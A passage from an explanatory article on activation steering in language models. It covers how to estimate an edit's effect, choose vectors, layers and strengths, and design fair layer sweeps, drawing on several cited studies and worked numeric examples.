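Shafran and Geva then steered on 16,000 web texts and compared cases where each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The three factors multiply to the first-order effect by definition, so the result mostly confirms that the first-order estimate holds for edits of the size they made.

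### Causal probes

The same analysis can improve a steering vector. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged G over their example texts and kept the 128 directions with the largest eigenvalues. They then trained a linear probe as usual but constrained its direction to the subspace spanned by those 128 directions. They call the result a causal probe.

The test of the probes used 16 neutral openings, such as "The main takeaway is". A language model scored how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the final score combined the two. Causal probes had a higher median score than ordinary probes, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, with the largest gains in the early and middle layers. The causal probes were slightly worse at detecting the concept, with 90.4% accuracy instead of 93.8%.

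However, causal probes often did only about as well as a difference of means, which needs no Jacobian. The experiment is therefore more useful for explaining why probe directions steer badly than for finding a better vector.

The factors seem more useful for choosing which tokens to steer. In another test, Shafran and Geva kept the difference-of-means vector but added it at only a quarter of the positions. Choosing the positions with the highest estimated effect beat choosing them at random in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. However, this method requires recalculating the estimate for every new token.

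### Steering with fewer side effects

Wang, Zhao and colleagues use G to look for the edit δ that produces a chosen change ρ in a concept while changing the output as little as possible:

minimize ½ δᵀGδ, with qᵀδ = ρ

where q is the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest. The solution is proportional to G⁻¹q, with a small correction because G usually has no exact inverse.

Suppose q = (1, 1), ρ = 0.2, and G weights movement along the first coordinate nine times as heavily as along the second. Moving along q gives δ = (0.1, 0.1) and an estimated KL divergence of 0.05. The best edit is (0.02, 0.18), which changes the concept by the same amount with an estimated KL divergence of 0.018. Adding q itself amounts to assuming that G weights every direction equally.

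They tested this on three changes to verbs, such as from "run" to "running", and compared methods at the same change in the concept. The side effects were the KL divergence among all tokens unrelated to the change. The median ratio shows how many times larger the side effects of the other method were:

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
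| Activation Addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| The same procedure with every direction counted equally | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The figures for the two larger models cover only the early and middle layers. At about 75% depth, the advantage over the version that counts every direction equally was no longer statistically significant. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to G being more even at that depth, which leaves less to correct. The correction therefore helps most at the depths where people usually steer.

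A difference of means still had smaller side effects in about three out of ten cases. The comparisons exclude cases where either method failed to reach the target. In the larger models, each edit takes a few hundred partial forward passes, compared with a single addition for a difference of means.

### Where the estimate stops working

G describes only the region near the unsteered state, and large edits move outside it. In the three-token example where "wedding" has probability 0.01, the formula sets α at about 2 for a KL divergence of 0.02, but the true divergence at that strength is about 0.04. Wang, Zhao and colleagues partly avoid this error by taking many small steps, and on GPT-2 they recalculate G after each one.

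The softmax can also reverse the effect of a vector as α grows. Suppose each unit of α raises the logit of "wedding" by 2 and that of "marriage" by 3, and leaves "game" alone:

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wedding" | 20% | 35% | 21% | 9% |
| "marriage" | 10% | 48% | 78% | 91% |
| "game" | 70% | 17% | 1% | 0% |

The probability of "wedding" rises only while its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average growth rate of all the logits. As "marriage" takes over, that average climbs and the probability of "wedding" falls. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that most tokens follow such a curve in a simplified model with no layers after the edit, and reports the same pattern in real language models. The peak comes at a different α for each context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. An estimate taken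 at α = 0 predicts the initial rise of "wedding" but not its later fall.

Shafran and Geva keep the text that follows fixed when they calculate the sum over later tokens, so the sum also misses some effects of steering. In real use, steering can change the next word, which then affects everything after it. If a vector makes the model write "a" instead of "an", the estimate leaves out the effect on the noun.

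The list of tokens is another weak point. Shafran and Geva had GPT-4.1-mini write sentences that express each concept and neutral sentences that don't, then kept every token that occurred only in the first group. If one of the wedding sentences mentions a lake and no neutral sentence does, "lake" goes on the list. For a trait such as conscientiousness, probably no list of words would be adequate.

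The pullback supplies only half of what was missing. It measures what an edit does, but not how much of a concept a state contains, and it can't show that a concept has yet to form. In the calendar problems, turning "January" into "March" in the first layer strongly affects the final answer, although no state in that layer contains the answer. The pullback also can't detect when an edit creates a state the model would never produce, so researchers still have to run the steered model and read its output to find out.

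## What a layer sweep can and cannot show

If the score in a layer sweep peaks at layer 15, the sweep shows only that one kind of vector, at the strengths tried, raised that score the most at that layer of one model. It doesn't show that the concept is located there. To get a high score, the vector has to capture the concept, the strength has to suit the layer, the later layers have to act on the change, and the scoring has to detect it, all well enough. The sweep doesn't show which of these conditions failed when a layer scores low.

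Even if steering clearly works best at one layer, that doesn't show the concept is represented there. An edit can work by changing the information the model later uses to compute the concept, as it did in the calendar problems.

### A fixed strength can pick the wrong layer

Suppose a researcher steers at three layers with vectors of length one, uses α = 10 throughout, and counts the answers that express the concept in fluent text. The numbers in this table are invented, and the angles assume that the vector is perpendicular to the state:

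| Layer | Length of the state | Turn at α = 10 | Success at α = 10 | Best α for this layer | Turn at the best α | Success at the best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 45° | 20% | 3 | 17° | 70% |
| 15 | 20 | 27° | 60% | 10 | 27° | 60% |
| 24 | 40 | 14° | 25% | 24 | 31° | 55% |

In a sweep that uses α = 10 at every layer, layer 15 works best by a wide margin. The steering is so strong at layer 8 that the text breaks down, and too weak at layer 24 to have much effect. When each layer gets its own best α, layer 8 works best, so the first sweep shows only which layer suits α = 10.

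Published sweeps can have this problem. Nguyen and colleagues kept α at 1 for every layer in their test of conscientiousness. Leaving the vectors unscaled partly made up for this, but steering may have done harm at some layers only because α was too large there.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, avoided this by trying five strengths at each of 22 layers, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour. But their sweep covered only layers 10 to 31 in all three of their models, so it can't show whether layer 35 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, would have worked better. They left out the other layers because earlier studies had found them hard to steer.

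### Layer profiles that did not recur

A well-tuned result may still hold only for the model that produced it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) took three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models and tested them on up to 36, from 14 families and with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. All three rely on assumptions about what happens at which layer, though none is difference of means.

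DoLa compares the model's final prediction with the logit lens prediction at an earlier layer, then favours the tokens whose probability has risen most in between. This assumes that facts emerge gradually. Da Silva and colleagues found that true and false answers became likely at the same layer, so an earlier layer gave little help in telling them apart.

The original DoLa paper reported that the method raised Llama 7B's share of probability on true answers from 41% to 64% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But that calculation left out the softmax, and with the softmax included, the share reached only 52%. Of the nine other models, only Pythia improved clearly on this measure, while Qwen2-72B fell from 63% to 46%.

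Function vectors and task vectors transfer a task, such as naming a country's capital, from a prompt with worked examples to one without. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, added to the state at one layer. A task vector replaces the state with one recorded after the examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried both at every layer on 11 tasks and compared the accuracy with what the model achieves when it sees five examples. The figures are the shares of model–task combinations that passed each mark:

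| Method | More than half of the five-example accuracy | More than 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search over settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Earlier papers reported that both methods work in a cluster of early or middle layers. In the larger test, the best layers varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer.

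Many of these failures came from the settings, since searching over the number of heads and the strength more than doubled the share of function vectors that passed the 90% mark. For capitals, a vector from 2 of GPT-J's 448 heads worked almost as well as any, while Mistral-7B didn't respond until the vector combined 128 heads. A sweep of Mistral with a 16-head vector would have found little at any layer. The figures after the search are still biased upward, because they use the best setting for each combination on only 50 test pairs.

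Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' size, attention type, vocabulary and other properties, and found no clear pattern. The best layer may be more consistent for difference-of-means steering of traits, since *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found it near the middle in all four models.

### A vector from the wrong token

A sweep can also fail because the researcher measured the vector at an unsuitable token. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested this with 512 concepts, such as a fear of marriage or the love of a particular place. Half of their prompts began with an instruction to play someone with that trait, and the other half didn't. All the prompts ended with the same four tokens, which announce the model's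 turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The researchers extracted vectors at each of these tokens and recorded the percentage of concepts towards which they could steer Llama-3.1-8B:

| Token that supplied the vector | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
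| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

Earlier work on these concepts used vectors from the closing marker, and about 90% of the fears seemed impossible to steer with them. The table implies that at least 72% of those failures would have succeeded with a vector from the opening marker. So when a vector fails, the most likely explanation may be that a better one exists, and the failure is poor evidence that the concept is absent. However, the closing marker works better for moods.

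The vectors in the table come from a supervised method, but Davarmanesh and colleagues report similar differences for other methods, including difference of means. They address this by picking, at each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction. They also stopped treating all prompts with the instruction as equally good examples, because an instruction to fear snakes has more effect on an answer about one's greatest fear than on one about the colour of the sky. They trained the vector to predict how strongly the chosen token attends to the instruction in each prompt, and this second change raised the success rate above 90%.

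These experiments steered many layers at once, so they don't show how a single-layer sweep would have changed. But such a sweep depends on the same kind of vector and usually takes it from the same token at every layer. Because attention moves information between tokens, a layer may do worse in the sweep only because the concept is still at an earlier token at that layer, or has already moved to a later one.

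The study gives another reason not to reuse one model's layer choice in another. Davarmanesh and colleagues scored each layer by how often the chosen token's attention to the instruction was unusually high. Steering only high-scoring layers worked much better than steering only low-scoring ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were generally highest in layers 5 to 20 of 32. In Llama-3.3-70B, they were high mainly in the early layers, with a second group at layers 65 to 75 of 80 for places and personas. In the larger Qwen models, the high scores were in the later layers.

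A sweep can also bias a later comparison between vectors. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layers by sweeping with a difference-of-means vector and acknowledges that this mildly favours that vector over the alternatives. It selected a block of five neighbouring layers because the effect was spread across them. When a sweep identifies a single best layer, the effect may likewise extend across neighbouring layers.

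### Rewording the examples

The chosen layer may also depend on the wording of the examples. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, reworded the contrast examples, trying to preserve their meaning, and then chose the layer again with LayerNavigator, a score that needs no steering runs. They tested six traits in five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The choice often moved by several layers, and by as many as 20.

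They also ran full sweeps to find which layer worked best. For difference-of-means vectors on three traits in Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator's choice was one or two layers from the best layer with the original text and 9 to 17 layers away after the rewording. Its choice had moved by only one to five layers on average, so the best layer must have moved by at least seven. Rewording the text therefore changes the result of a full sweep as well as that of the shortcut.

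Le and Le chose the rewordings to make steering fail, so ordinary typos and paraphrases would probably weaken it less. They also scored only Yes/No answers. Where many layers work about equally well, the top-scoring layer can be far from the previous one with little loss in steering performance. Still, current methods of layer selection look fragile, and the layer that works best on one set of tidy questions may not be the best for real users.

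### One answer token or a whole response

Many sweeps score a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. This is precise and takes little compute, but it can't show whether the model would write a sensible paragraph under the same steering. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead had models follow ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens while being steered towards a concept. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

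The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is low if any of them is low. A response that keeps mentioning weddings but ignores the question might get 2, 0 and 2. A response with a clear but slightly clumsy mention of them might get 2, 1 and 1. The ordinary average is 1.33 in both cases, but the harmonic mean is 0 for the first and 1.2 for the second.

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each layer. These are the results for difference of means:

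| Model and layer | Depth | Detection of the concept (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 38% | 0.948 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 0.946 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 0.955 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 74% | 0.921 | 0.158 |

Steering worked better at the earlier layer in both models, though detection was about equally good at both layers. But late layers worked best for Billa's single-token facts in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. Both the concepts and the scoring differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. All the steering scores are also low. Difference of means averaged 0.239, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894.

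The best layer can depend on the score used. At the later layers, stronger steering generally kept increasing the concept's presence, while at the earlier layers the concept's presence rose and then fell. Stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions at every layer. A sweep that uses a large α and counts only mentions of the concept will therefore tend to favour late layers, even at settings where the response no longer answers the question.

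Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use whole responses to choose the place to steer as well as to judge the result. They look for attention heads instead of layers. For example, they tell the model to answer a question in prose, but replace one head's output with its output from a run in which the instruction asked for verse. They then calculate

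effect = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

where both responses are complete texts that the model wrote earlier. The log-probability of a text is the sum over its tokens, so every word counts towards the ranking of the heads. An answer letter would be of little use here, because no single token makes a text verse.

They then steered with the top-ranked heads in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. A response counted as a success only if a language model gave it the highest rating for the concept, relevance and fluency. Averaged over models, tasks and settings, steering with these heads succeeded in 40% of cases, compared with 34% for heads chosen by linear probes and 27% for heads chosen at random.

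In a task meant to make the model less sycophantic about users' poems, steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. Without that baseline, any method of choosing heads would have looked excellent. The researchers also used the same 50 prompts to rank the heads, build the vectors and test the steering. On new prompts of a different kind, where experts shared their opinions, the best method succeeded only 10–30% of the time. The researchers leave open whether single-token and long-form scoring would identify the same places in a model.

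Hundia and colleagues provide some evidence that layers can transfer between the two. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, with multiple-choice questions and with free responses. In each setting, they built vectors from matching examples and tried the three layers with the highest separation score, d′. The best of these three layers achieved a median of 97% of the improvement available from a full sweep for multiple-choice questions, and 90–100% for free responses, depending on which tokens supplied the vector.

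A related measure, the position of a steered state between the two group means, transferred less well. It helped predict whether steering would succeed on a given multiple-choice question, at least for behaviours with a high d′, but was unreliable for free responses.

### How to run a sound sweep

A sound sweep uses three separate sets of prompts, one to compute the vectors, one to choose the layer and strength, and one to report the result. The third set matters because the top score in a sweep is partly due to luck. Suppose 32 layers all have a true success rate of 60% and the researcher tests each on 50 prompts. Chance alone moves each result by about 7 percentage points, and if the layers' errors are independent, the best one will score about 74% on average. On new prompts, it will average 60%. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledged a related risk in their study of resistance, where they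 had chosen layers after seeing the results.

The next step is to try several strengths at each layer. Setting α as a share of the state's length is a sensible start, but matching the edits by how much they disturb the output gives a fairer comparison. At each layer, the researcher raises α until the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts differ from the unsteered ones by a chosen KL divergence, such as 0.05. The estimate from the previous section can supply the first guess for α, and steered runs can correct it. The researcher can then compare how much of the concept each layer's edit produces for the same disturbance. This comparison is worth repeating at a few KL divergences, because the best layer for gentle edits may not be the best for strong ones.

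A sweep should also test random vectors at each layer, scaled to cause the same KL divergence. If random vectors produce the concept in 50% of responses and the steering vector does so in 55%, the layer is easy to disturb but the vector adds little. Other useful baselines are a randomly chosen layer, which did surprisingly well in the earlier comparison of trait-steering methods, and a fixed layer near the middle, which the sweep must beat to be worth running.

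When outputs are longer than an answer letter, the scoring should cover the concept, relevance, fluency and side effects on unrelated tasks. If a language model does the scoring, people should check a sample of its scores. In the study of attention heads, the judge agreed with a human on 82–95% of responses, depending on the question. An error rate of several percent can hide the difference between two neighbouring layers.

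With 32 layers, six strengths and 100 prompts, a full sweep requires 19,200 responses for a single concept, not counting any for random vectors. Testing every fourth layer first cuts this to 4,800, and the researcher can then test the layers around the best ones. This could miss a narrow peak, but the effect often seems to extend over several neighbouring layers.

Reporting the whole curve is better than reporting only the best layer. The researcher can also check how stable the best layer is by resampling the prompts used to choose it, with replacement, and picking the best layer each time. If the result ranges from layer 12 to layer 20, the sweep gives no good reason to prefer layer 15 to the others in that range. Repeating the sweep with reworded examples and in a second model would show whether the range holds more widely.

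A layer that does worse than others in a sweep may still contain the concept, so it needs further tests. A vector taken from another token or a neighbouring layer may work better. Researchers can also train a vector at the weaker layer, as Sinii and colleagues did for maths, where almost every layer turned out to be usable. If all of these fail, it becomes more plausible that the layer lacks the concept. If the trained vector works, the layer can be used for steering, but its unsteered state may still lack the concept, because training can find a vector that makes later layers produce it.
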